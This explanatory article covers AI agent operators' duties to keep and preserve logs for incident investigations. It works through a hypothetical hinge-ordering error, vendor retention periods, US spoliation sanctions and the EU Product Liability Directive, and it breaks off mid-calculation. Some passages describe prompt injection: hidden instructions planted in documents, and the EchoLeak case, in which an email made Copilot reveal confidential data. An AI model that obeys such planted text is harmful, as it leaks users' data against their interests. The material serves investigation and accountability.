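# Record-keeping duties for AI agent operators when incidents are investigated

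## What records an AI agent leaves and who holds them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as browsers, databases and payment services. The operator ("deployer" in EU law) is the company or person that runs an agent for its own purposes. The developer ("provider") is the company that makes the underlying model and usually hosts it. An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm.

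After an incident, investigators and courts have to establish what the agent did and why. Agents often work with nobody watching, so this depends on records of the agent's instructions and actions, the documents it read, and the version of the model that was running. Operators, developers and their contractors largely decide which of these records to store and when to delete them. Record-keeping duties limit this freedom. Some apply specifically to AI systems, while others come from the general law of evidence or the regulation of a trade.

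### One night's work by a purchasing agent

In a hypothetical case, a furniture manufacturer runs a purchasing agent on a model that a developer hosts. The manufacturer's own scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs and carries out its tool calls, runs on a rented cloud host. The agent can read and send company email, edit a contract database and place orders through a software vendor's ordering service.

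At 17:30 the purchasing manager types an instruction to an AI agent to update the hinge contract to match the supplier's new price list and order enough hinges for the spring. The factory needs 4,800. The contract lists a price of €1.80 per hinge, but the new list gives a price of €20 per box of ten. During the night the agent changes the contract entry to €20 per box, emails the supplier to accept the price and, at 02:14, orders 4,800 units. Because each unit is now a box, the manufacturer has bought 48,000 hinges, ten times what it needs, for €96,000. In the morning the supplier declines to cancel the order.

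| Step | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The manager gives the instruction | Text of the instruction, her name, the time | Operator, on its cloud host; perhaps the user's own computer |
| The agent signs in to company systems | Account, time, system entered | Cloud host, for the operator |
| The scaffolding calls the model | Full input, reasoning trace, output, model version | Developer, for a limited time; operator, if its code saves them (some developers pass on only a summary of the reasoning) |
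| The agent reads the price list | Email and attachment, mailbox access entry | Supplier, operator, email host |
| The agent reprices the contract | Tool call, old and new contract entries | Operator, database vendor |
| The agent emails the supplier | Sent and received copies | Operator, supplier |
| The agent places the order | Tool call, contents of the order form, confirmation | Operator, ordering vendor, supplier |

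Who holds the records depends on how the operator buys its model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data of customers who call its Claude models directly, while Amazon or Google processes the data of customers who use the versions those companies manage. Some tools leave little with the model developer beyond the model call. The customer's own environment stores the screenshots from Claude's computer use and the files of the memory tool, in which an agent keeps notes from one session to the next. Outside tools add further holders. OpenAI warns customers that a tool server reached through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools) is a third-party service with its own retention policy.

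The operator's own log contains whatever its designers chose to record. Microsoft's documentation for its SRE Agent, which deals with faults in cloud systems, lists nine types of event that the software logs automatically. A tool event includes the tool's name, the arguments and the result. Other events cover human approvals, handoffs between agents and the start and end of each session, and a trace number links all events from the same request. The main fields for a model call are the names of the agent and the model, a conversation number and the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out. A log like this would show that the purchasing agent ordered 4,800 units and what the ordering service replied, but not the full text that the model received before it produced that number.

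Sign-in records help establish who acted. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra, a dedicated field distinguishes agents from people and ordinary software. If the manufacturer had instead let the agent use the purchasing manager's login, the night's entries would probably look like her work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain. The list includes the agent's identity and the whole chain of delegation from the human or agent that started the task.

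### Matching records to causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) connects such records to the causes of an incident. Its approach draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain from an organisation's practices to an individual's slip.

System factors stay the same from one use of an agent to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, the scaffolding, and the system prompt, which contains the instructions that apply to every task. Contextual factors are specific to a single use and cover how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are visible failures in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. These errors are the most immediate cause of harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so a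 single incident can have causes of all three kinds. "Cognitive" is used here as an analytic label, without assuming that agents think as people do.

To test for these causes, investigators need three groups of information. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. System documentation and access include technical descriptions, change logs, settings and the ability to run the system. Tool information covers what each tool could do, which version the agent used, and the tool's state before and after use.

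Several explanations fit the €96,000 order. The scaffolding may have cut the database's reply short, so that the words "box of ten" never reached the model. That would be a system factor, and investigators could test for it by comparing the reply the database sent with the input the model received. If the words are missing from the input, the scaffolding is at fault; otherwise, investigators would turn to how the model handled them. They could not make this comparison if the operator had logged tool results but not model inputs.

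Hidden text in the price list would be a contextual factor. Attackers plant instructions for agents in emails and web pages, which security researchers call prompt injection. Investigators need the file exactly as the agent read it, including any text too small or too pale for a person to notice. A clean file rules out the price list as the source, though an instruction could still have entered through another document or the agent's memory. The supplier has its own copy, and any difference between the two would itself be evidence.

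The ordering form might also have a quantity box with no unit. The vendor may have changed the form since, so investigators need the version that was live that night, and the contract entry as it stood before and after it was edited. Ezell and colleagues want operators and developers to keep such details because activity logs can miss them.

To tell one cognitive error from another, investigators would turn to the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. If the trace contains the figure "480 boxes" and the order reads 4,800, the agent failed in execution. If the trace treats hinges and units as the same thing, the agent failed in understanding. Ezell and colleagues treat traces as relevant to all three kinds of cause, along with the model's actions and the log's timestamps and identifiers. They treat user prompts as relevant only to context, and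 change logs as relevant only to the system. A trace can support an explanation but not settle it because, as they also note, written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the output.

A recent model update is harder to assess. The version number in the log and the developer's change log can show that the model was updated the day before. Someone would have to run the old and new versions on the same input, probably many times, to find out whether the update mattered.

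Ezell and colleagues could only partly explain EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, from public information. Researchers had found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues identified weak filtering and the malicious email as factors, but could not tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request or recognized them and complied anyway. Determining which occurred would require the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace, which the public advisories leave out.

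Pustozerova and colleagues, who write about deliberate attacks, add the agent's memory reads and writes and the messages between cooperating agents. Manipulated text may exist only before or during a run, so they call for storing the full context in tamper-proof form. In the hinge case, a false note that the agent saved weeks earlier could have caused the error, and a log of that night's emails and orders would not show where the note came from.

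### Model state

Investigators need the model state to replay an incident, which means running the agent again under the same conditions. The model state consists of the exact model version and its weights (the numbers that training produced), the settings, the system prompt, the scaffolding, the agent's memory and the data it retrieved. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and the seed, which is the starting point for the random draws.

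An operator that uses a hosted model can preserve only part of the system. It can save its system prompt, code, memory files and reference files such as price lists, and record the model's name and version. It cannot copy the weights, which stay on the developer's or cloud host's machines, or preserve the temporary data around the model. At OpenAI, data from prompt caching, which spares the model from processing the same text twice, expires within 24 hours, and the containers in which a model runs code lose their files when they expire. Anthropic holds the contents of its message threads only in memory and deletes them within an hour of last use. A developer can also withdraw a whole service, as OpenAI did with its Videos API on September 24, 2026.

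Replay therefore depends on whether the developer still has the old version and lets investigators run it. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes for serious incidents, either on the developer's premises or through special interfaces. Without such access, the manufacturer can only reconstruct what happened from records.

Some of the agent's state that the manufacturer itself holds is also at risk. On the morning after the order, an engineer will want to add a line about boxes and units to the system prompt, and the agent's next run may overwrite its notes. Unless someone copies the original prompt and notes first, that evidence could be lost.

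### How long the records last

Retention means routinely keeping records for a set period, before any dispute exists. For a company that reaches a model through an API (the interface by which one program calls another), the usual retention period is 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and OpenAI's documentation give this figure, as does Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* for the strongest Claude models. Retention of the operator's own logs depends on its cloud host's settings, which Microsoft's *Manage data retention in a Log Analytics workspace* describes for Microsoft customers.

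| Record | Default period | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs of API calls | Deletion within 30 days | Anthropic |
| The same, for covered models | 30 days | Anthropic |
| Sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Anthropic |
| Content that safety systems flag | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | Anthropic |
| Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
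| Response data in the Responses API | At least 30 days | OpenAI |
| Stored conversations and agents | Until the customer deletes them | OpenAI |
| Entra sign-in and audit logs, including those for agents | 7 days on the free tier, 30 days on paid tiers | Microsoft |
| Copilot audit entries | 180 days | Microsoft |
| Transcripts of Copilot Studio agents | 30 days | Microsoft |
| Application Insights logs, such as those of the SRE Agent | 90 days; the operator can extend this to 12 years | Microsoft |

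By default, OpenAI's Responses API, an interface through which programs call its models, stores response data for at least 30 days. Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, and OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, so these records may be gone sooner. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, prompts and outputs are not retained by default, except for covered models. These are its Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and since June 9, 2026, retention has been a general condition of using them. Anthropic says it retains this data to detect misuse, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An operator takes a risk if it relies on data kept for misuse detection as its own archive.

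The text of a conversation is often easier to lose than the record that it took place. Microsoft's Copilot audit entries contain the user, the time, the files Copilot opened and the agent's version, but only ID numbers for the messages. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, the text is stored in separate transcripts. An administrator can turn off the saving of transcripts, and turning it back on does not recover the conversations in between. Similarly, a customer that upgrades from the free tier after an incident still sees only the last seven days of sign-in logs.

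Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on employees' machines for six years by default when the organisation uses Anthropic's compliance interface. This suggests that short periods elsewhere reflect choice more than technical limits. The user may also have a copy, since Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves its session transcripts in plain text on the user's computer for 30 days.

Under zero data retention, which customers need the developer's approval to use, the developer does not store prompts and outputs after processing, subject to exceptions. Anthropic still retains the results of its safety classifiers, may store data where the law requires it, and may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. The arrangement does not cover features that require storage, such as hosted agents and uploaded files. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026)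 previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on customer-controlled infrastructure.

Zero data retention restricts only the developer. The manufacturer can still log every prompt, and its log will then normally be the only full record of what the model received and produced.

### Holds, discovery and the separate duties

A litigation hold suspends routine deletion once a dispute or investigation is reasonably expected. Someone has to find and stop the deletion jobs. In Copilot Studio, for example, an administrator would cancel Microsoft's preset job, "Bulk Delete Conversation Transcript Records Older Than 1 Month". Developers also allow for such legal duties in their policies. OpenAI, for instance, removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

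Suppose the manufacturer used the services in the table on their default settings and imposed a hold only when the supplier's lawyer wrote on day 45. By then, the developer's copy of the prompts, the sign-in entries and any Copilot Studio transcript would ordinarily have been deleted. The Application Insights logs, the emails and the supplier's order record would survive. The parties could prove what the agent ordered but might never learn what the model had received. A court could well decide that the duty to preserve began much earlier, on the morning the supplier refused to cancel.

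E-discovery is the process of identifying, preserving and exchanging electronic records in a lawsuit. Spoliation is the loss, alteration or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Courts can punish it, for instance by drawing an adverse inference, which means concluding that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Suppose the manufacturer's engineer exports the agent's log to a spreadsheet, removes some columns to make it readable and emails it to a lawyer. Even if the remaining figures are all correct, the supplier can ask what the missing columns contained and who else could edit the file.

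Creating a record, keeping it and handing it over are separate duties. A litigation hold requires the manufacturer to keep the order log it has, but generally does not require it to have logged the model's inputs, which would take a separate logging rule. On day 10 the developer may still have the night's prompts, but the supplier has no contract with the developer and would usually need a court's help to see them. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence an operator should log from the part an incident report should disclose, because full logs can contain personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in the incident report and have developers and operators store the complete ones, for a default period that they could extend, in case investigators ask for them.

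## What courts do when records are missing

In the United States, companies have a general common-law duty to preserve evidence for lawsuits they can foresee, and it applies to an AI agent's logs as it does to emails. When a party loses electronic records that it should have kept, federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive lets a court order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it does not. Both systems work best on records that existed when the dispute began, so an operator that never logged its agent's inputs faces much less risk under either.

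### When the duty begins

The standard account of when the duty to preserve records begins comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003), a discrimination suit against the bank UBS. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, wanted emails that the bank had stored on backup tapes, and some of the tapes had gone missing. Judge Scheindlin held that the duty begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation. Zubulake filed her complaint with the federal agency that handles job discrimination in August 2001, but Scheindlin dated the duty to April because almost everyone who worked with Zubulake had recognised by then that she might sue. Colleagues were labelling emails about her as privileged legal correspondence although no lawyer received them, and her supervisor later admitted that a lawsuit had been at the back of his mind. Scheindlin added that one or two employees' worry about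 a lawsuit would not generally oblige a whole firm to preserve records.

From that date a company must impose a litigation hold. Scheindlin did not expect UBS to keep every email and tape, because such a rule would cripple large companies that are almost always in some lawsuit. The duty covers what a party knows, or should know, to be relevant, including the files of the "key players" in the dispute. According to eDiscovery Law's *Zubulake V* (2004), a later ruling in the same case required lawyers to find out where their client's data is. They must ask IT staff how deletion works in practice and the key players how they store information.

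Suppose the hinge supplier is American and sues the furniture manufacturer in a federal court for the €96,000. The purchasing manager's worry on the morning after the order might not be enough to oblige the company to preserve its records. A lawsuit becomes plainly foreseeable once she has told her director and the company has decided not to pay, probably within days of the order and long before the supplier's lawyer writes on day 45. The manufacturer's lawyer would then need to speak to the engineer who maintains the scaffolding, who knows which model inputs the code saves and when the copies expire.

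Efforts to preserve records have to be proportionate. Under the official notes to Rule 37(e), reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, judges should consider a party's resources and litigation experience, and the party may choose a cheaper method that is substantially as effective. Judges should also avoid hindsight, because early signs of a dispute often don't show which information will matter. Proportionality would not help the manufacturer much here, because exporting one night's session, the system prompt and the agent's memory files might take an engineer an afternoon. The manufacturer would have a better argument against a demand to stop all deletion for all its agents until the case ends.

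### Logs that a vendor holds

Rule 34, which governs requests for documents, covers data in a party's "possession, custody, or control". The prompts on the developer's servers are not in the manufacturer's possession or custody, so the rule covers them only if the manufacturer controls them. Federal courts disagree about what "control" means, and ABA Litigation News (2020) distinguishes three tests. Under the legal right test, a company controls data that it has a right to obtain, for instance under its contract with the vendor. The legal right plus test adds a duty to tell the other side which third parties hold relevant data. Under the practical ability test, a company controls data that it could get if it tried.

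The test depends on which federal appeals circuit the court is in. *Navigating 'Control' in a Matrix of ESI Discovery* lists the Second Circuit, which includes New York, under the practical ability test, along with the Eighth, Eleventh and District of Columbia Circuits. It lists the First and Sixth under the legal right plus test, and the Fourth and Tenth under both, which suggests that judges within those two circuits differ. The Seventh has rejected the practical ability test.

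The law firm McGuireWoods applied these tests to AI vendors in 2026 on its blog, Subject to Inquiry. It thinks a court may well find that a customer has control of its usage data if it can export the data or get the vendor to suspend deletion. It also says courts might see a company that only licenses an AI tool as more distant from the data than the tool's developer. The question is not yet settled. The safe course for the manufacturer is to export the night's prompts, or ask the developer to hold them, before the usual 30-day retention period ends. Under zero data retention, the manufacturer can normally rely only on its own log.

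Courts have already dealt with similar losses outside AI. In the podcast *Meet and Confer*, Twigger discusses a September 2025 New York ruling in which a magistrate judge imposed sanctions under Rule 37(e)(1) over lost data from Google Analytics, a service that records website visits. That data, too, belongs to the customer in practice, but a vendor stores it.

*Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (2016), published by the Sedona Conference, a research group of judges and lawyers, would limit the customer's exposure. It recommends that, absent extraordinary circumstances, courts not sanction a party that told its opponent about a third party's data if the third party then fails to preserve it. This is reasonable when vendors keep data for a long time, but if they delete it after 30 days, notice given during a lawsuit will usually come too late. The supplier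 could subpoena the developer, but a company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to preserve evidence for it until a subpoena arrives, and few plaintiffs can file suit and serve one within a month.

### Rule 37(e), element by element

A judge applying the rule must first find that the party should have preserved the information because litigation was under way or foreseeable. The rule does not apply to information lost before then. In the hinge case, this limit protects the manufacturer if a record expired on the night of the order, but probably not if it expired on day 30.

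The party must also have failed to take reasonable steps, and the loss must follow from that failure. Under the official notes, those steps need not be perfect, and a party may not be able to prevent losses from floods, malicious software attacks or the failure of a cloud service. Judges may still examine whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it. Austin reported on the blog *eDiscovery Today* in October 2025 that a systemic glitch in Microsoft Purview, a product that companies use to manage their data, led to no sanctions. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* (2026) describes a case in which a routine migration to another system, during a five-year pause in the lawsuit, led to a sanctions order. An operator that lets a scheduled 30-day deletion run after an incident looks more like the company in the migration case, because it could have foreseen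 the loss.

The next condition is that nobody can restore or replace the information. If the supplier's and the ordering vendor's copies of the night's emails and order supply the missing information, the judge should take no further measures. The full input to the model is harder to replace, because often only the operator and the developer ever had it. Running the agent again would not restore the lost record, because a model can give a different output on the same input.

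In *SA&H Alabama Holdings, LLC v. Last Minute Investments B Inc* (2026), a dispute over the sale of several heating and air-conditioning businesses, the seller, Jason Gerstman, handed over call logs that omitted calls he admitted making. He denied deleting any and pointed out that the buyers had not subpoenaed his telephone provider for other copies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found no spoliation of the call logs because the buyers had not shown that he suppressed or withheld them, and an unexplained gap was not enough to show it.

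If the party's opponent meets all these conditions and the loss has caused prejudice, Rule 37(e)(1) allows measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge can exclude specific evidence, let both sides tell the jury about the loss, or order the party to pay costs. For example, if the manufacturer's engineer wants to testify that the words "box of ten" never reached the model, the judge could exclude the testimony because the lost input might have contradicted it. The judge could not use this part of the rule to bar the manufacturer's entire defence, which would be too severe under the official notes without proof of intent.

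Prejudice is hard to prove when the evidence no longer exists. Scheindlin, by then a retired judge, told ProPublica for *How Corporate Lawyers Made It Harder to Punish Companies* that it was "logically impossible" to show harm from information one cannot see. The official notes leave much to the judge. They assign the burden of proving prejudice to neither side and acknowledge that placing it on the party that did not lose the data may be unfair.

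A court may impose the severe sanctions in Rule 37(e)(2) only if it finds that a party intended to deprive its opponent of the information in the litigation. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment, which means the party loses without a trial on the merits. The court need not separately find prejudice, because intentional destruction itself suggests that the evidence mattered. Gerstman's conduct met this standard for a different set of records, text messages to a former employee. He admitted deleting them in early 2024, after writing in October 2023 that he would not put it past the buyers to withhold money or sue. His lawyers had for months told the buyers that his messages were complete. The court ordered an adverse inference about the texts and awarded the buyers some of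 their legal fees.

Carelessness and delay do not amount to intent. Sidley's *September's Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2024) summarises a case that shows how the rule's two parts differ. A defendant in New York added several employees to its litigation hold three days after it had deleted their data. The court granted sanctions but declined to find intent, because the defendant had credible explanations for the delay. An operator that learned too late about its developer's 30-day schedule would probably make the same argument.

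### What changed in 2015

The intent requirement is fairly new. The 2006 version of Rule 37(e) protected parties from sanctions for data lost through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system, but left much to individual judges. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, courts in several circuits had held that negligence could be enough for an adverse inference. Companies complained that they were keeping vast amounts of data for fear of a mistake. The amendment that took effect on December 1, 2015 set one standard for federal courts and ruled out adverse inferences for negligence, even gross negligence.

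The official notes defend reserving adverse inferences for deliberate destruction. If someone destroys a document to keep it out of court, the document was probably harmful to that person. If someone loses it by accident, it could have helped either side, and inferring that it was harmful might distort the trial more than the loss did. The argument is sound, but it does not address the incentive to be careless. A company that expects its logs to be harmful has less reason to check whether automatic deletion is still running.

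The older standard also helped parties harmed by lost evidence less than its reputation suggests. In the 2003 ruling, Scheindlin found UBS negligent, and possibly reckless, over the missing tapes, but she refused an adverse inference because the emails recovered by then gave no reason to think the lost ones would support Zubulake's case. UBS had to pay for further questioning of witnesses. Zubulake obtained the inference in the later ruling.

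The amendment covers only electronic information. If an AI agent operates a machine that injures someone, the agent's log falls under Rule 37(e), but the older law on physical evidence still applies to the damaged machine. Within the same case, the two can require proof of different states of mind before a court sanctions a party for losing evidence.

### Recklessness in Delaware

State courts have their own rules. Delaware's are important because many American companies are incorporated there and litigate merger disputes in its Court of Chancery. That court's Rule 37(e) resembles the federal one, but permits an adverse inference, dismissal or default when a party "acted recklessly or with the intent" to deprive its opponent of the information.

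Laster (2026) applied it in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* on May 26, 2026, the same day as the federal ruling against Gerstman. Shareholders of WWE, a wrestling company, claim that its controlling shareholder, Vince McMahon, steered a merger towards a friend who had offered him a continuing role and help with a federal investigation. In June 2022 the company sent McMahon and several executives a litigation hold about allegations of sexual misconduct against him, instructing them to preserve text messages and deal with any automatic deletion. They kept using the messaging app Signal and repeatedly set chats to delete messages after an hour to a day. Several of these changes to the settings coincided with steps towards the merger.

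The executives argued that the hold covered only the misconduct and that a duty to preserve messages about a sale began with a second hold in January 2023. Laster disagreed because the misconduct and the merger were linked, so the same messages could bear on both. He also reasoned that sophisticated parties expect lawsuits over mergers, so the duty to preserve evidence about the sale had arisen by August 31, 2022, months before anyone sent a notice about it.

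Delaware gives the innocent party a lighter initial burden on prejudice than the federal rule guarantees. The shareholders only had to explain plausibly why the messages could have been relevant, and the executives then had to show that the loss did no harm. The executives pointed to a record of more than 37,000 documents, but Laster gave this little weight because people who delete selectively are likely to remove the most revealing messages.

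Laster defined recklessness as being aware that one's action or inaction may lead to the loss of evidence. A party is reckless if it knew of its duty, lost the messages and cannot explain why. As a sanction, he presumed five facts about the conduct of McMahon and Nick Khan, the company's president, including that the promised role had influenced McMahon's decisions. The defendants can still rebut these facts at trial, but only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. This burden has not yet been tested at trial. Bloomberg Government's *WWE Merger Trial Taken Off Calendar, Sparing McMahon for Now* (2026) reported that the trial was removed from the court's calendar days before its June 8 start, with no reason given.

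Paul Levesque's case is the most like an AI operator's. When Laster went through the Signal users one by one, he faulted Levesque, an executive, only for not checking his settings, but still counted him among those who had acted recklessly. By the same reasoning, a Delaware judge could find a manufacturer reckless if it received a litigation hold, knew that its developer deletes prompts after 30 days and did nothing. In federal court, the supplier would have to prove that the manufacturer let the deletion continue in order to keep the prompts from the supplier. The analogy is limited because most of the WWE executives had actively shortened the deletion periods, and Laster did not have to decide a case of inaction alone.

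### Destroying records as a crime

Deleting an agent's log can also be a federal crime. Section 1519 of Title 18 of the United States Code, enacted in 2002, sets a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The investigation need not have begun, because the section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency. It also applies to bankruptcy cases.

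The hinge dispute is a private contract disagreement, so deleting its records would not normally fall under Section 1519. Deleting them might fall under it if the agent had also filed false customs declarations and an engineer wiped the session to hide it from the customs authorities. Editing the log to hide an embarrassing tool call from them could also be a crime. Leaving logging switched off would be much harder to prosecute, because the section requires a record that someone destroyed or falsified.

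### Logs that never existed

Rule 37(e) likewise applies only to information that a party "should have" preserved and then lost. According to the official notes, it does not create a new duty to preserve. If the manufacturer's scaffolding logged tool results but never the model's inputs, the rule does not cover the inputs, because no record of them was lost. If the manufacturer logged the inputs but deleted them on schedule before anyone could foresee a lawsuit, it had no duty to keep them.

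When harm surfaces slowly, records are likely to expire before anyone looks for them. Suppose the purchasing agent had only changed the contract entry that night and placed no order until the spring. By the time the manufacturer discovered the wrong price, the developer and perhaps the manufacturer's own cloud host would have deleted the prompts months earlier. The cause of the error might then be impossible to prove, even though nobody had acted improperly.

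Lawyers advise companies to use this freedom. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) recommends keeping AI records for defined periods under a consistent policy, on the grounds that a company that stores every prompt builds up material for opponents in future lawsuits to search. The advice is defensible, since old prompts can contain personal data and storing everything costs money. But a retention schedule written to reduce exposure in lawsuits may not keep records as long as an accident investigator needs them.

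Two arguments could narrow the gap. The first is that an operator whose agents often cause disputes should anticipate more of them. Laster found that merger litigation is common enough to trigger the duty before anyone threatens to sue, and the same might apply to a company that has already settled a dozen claims over mistaken orders. American courts have not generally extended this reasoning to ordinary business records, and Scheindlin's concern about crippling large companies weighs against doing so. The second argument is that a separate law required the log. Under the official notes, judges may consider such a law, but its purpose may be unrelated to the lawsuit, and breaching it does not in itself prove that the operator acted unreasonably.

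If the court imposes no sanction, the burden of proof largely determines who is disadvantaged by the missing log. If the supplier sues for the price, it can prove the order from its own records. The manufacturer has to prove any defence, for example that the supplier must have noticed an obvious mistake, and the missing inputs make that harder. The manufacturer also needs the inputs if it sues the developer for a faulty model. Someone injured by an agent carries the burden of proof too but usually has no records, and can lose the case because the operator produces none.

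### Disclosure and presumptions in EU law

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes the burden of proof. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, so it covers AI systems.

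Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present complex evidence in an understandable form. The preamble extends disclosure to documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying available evidence.

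If the defendant does not disclose what the court has ordered, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to prove intent or negligence. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the damage in question, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, the court presumes a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty proving them despite disclosure. The preamble mentions the difficulty of explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

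The hinge order falls outside the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of non-professional data. A company that has bought too many hinges has a purely financial loss, and a European court would decide the case under national contract law and rules of evidence.

Suppose the furniture manufacturer also sells a motorised folding bed with an AI agent that opens and closes it on spoken request, and one night the bed closes on a customer's arm. The customer can now sue the manufacturer without proving fault. If the agent's log is on the manufacturer's cloud host and the company refuses to hand it over, the court presumes the bed was defective. The court could then also presume that the defect caused the injury, because a crushed arm is typical damage from a bed that closes at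 the wrong moment. However, it might first have to decide whether a presumed defect is enough to support a presumption of causation.

If the manufacturer never kept a log, the natural reading of "at the defendant's disposal" favours it, because it cannot disclose a log that does not exist and so has not failed to comply with the order. The duty to create documents does not help the customer, because the preamble limits it to compiling evidence that is already available. Logs that a developer holds under a contract that lets the manufacturer export them might count as being at the manufacturer's disposal, but the text does not define the phrase. It also does not settle what happens if the manufacturer had the log when the customer complained and deleted it before the court's order. Reading "disposal" as referring only to the day of the order would reward deletion, which is a strong reason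 for courts to read it more broadly or to apply national rules against frustrating an opponent's proof.

The customer could also argue the case in other ways. The missing log could add to the "excessive difficulties" that justify a presumption in complex cases, though the customer must still show that a defect or causation is likely. A video of the bed closing unprompted might be enough to show an obvious malfunction. If a safety law required the log, its absence could trigger the presumption for breach of mandatory requirements, but only if the requirement was meant to protect against this type of damage. A logging rule meant to help investigators after an accident may not meet that condition. No court has yet ruled on these points under the new Directive.

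Most operators are outside the Directive unless they are also manufacturers. If a hotel buys the bed and a guest is hurt, the guest can sue the bed's manufacturer but cannot use the Directive against the hotel merely because it ran the agent. Article 9 binds defendants, so it would not cover a log that only the hotel holds. However, the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. A hotel that wrote its own scaffolding around a hosted model, as the furniture company did for purchasing, might therefore count as the manufacturer of the resulting agent.

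The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have reached more operators. It covered claims based on fault and would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose and preserve evidence. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have done little for the hinge case anyway, because it referred to evidence at the defendant's disposal and an ordinary purchasing agent would probably not have been high-risk.

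### How often courts impose sanctions

Motions over lost evidence are rare in American federal courts. For *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases*, a study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, Lee (2011) searched the dockets of 19 federal districts. Of 131,992 civil cases filed in 2007 and 2008, 209 (about 0.15%) had a motion about spoliation. In the 153 cases with a motion for sanctions, judges granted 27 and denied 68, while most of the others had no ruling, often because the parties settled. Judges granted 20 (34%) of the 58 motions they decided that involved electronic evidence. The most common sanction was an adverse inference.

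These figures undercount disputes that never led to a motion. In an earlier survey that Lee cites, 7.7% of plaintiffs' lawyers in cases with electronic evidence said someone had raised a spoliation claim. The figures also predate the intent requirement. Cimplifi's *Know When to Hold Em* (2025) cites a legal database's count of 326 cases with spoliation disputes in 2024, still a small number next to the hundreds of thousands of new federal civil cases each year.

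ProPublica examined about 900 federal cases over six years with help from Logikcull, a company that sells software for handling electronic evidence.

| Type of sanction | Motions granted in 2014 | Motions granted in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse jury instruction or judgment against the party | 51% | 19% |
| Lesser penalties, mostly fines | 76% | 38% |

The timing suggests that the 2015 amendment made a large difference, and ProPublica also found judges who, once the new rule took effect, withdrew sanctions they had already imposed. But the comparison cannot isolate the rule's effect, because some lawyers told ProPublica that they had stopped filing such motions, so the cases in 2019 may differ from those in 2014. Logikcull's own analysis, *How rule revisions and growing expertise are “de-risking” eDiscovery*, reports that courts denied 82% of motions for the severest sanctions in 2018, but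 it counts a motion as denied even if the judge granted part of it. None of these studies measures how often a company that loses damaging logs is sanctioned, which is what an operator would most like to know.

### What losing the logs is worth

A simple calculation shows how these rules affect an operator's choices. Suppose a dispute over the hinge order has reached the point where the manufacturer has a duty to preserve its logs, and the logs look bad. The chance that a court holds it liable is 0.6 with the logs, 0.2 without them, and 0.7 if the court draws an adverse inference from their loss. These numbers are illustrative. If q is the chance of an adverse inference, the chance of liability after losing the logs is

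0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.5q.

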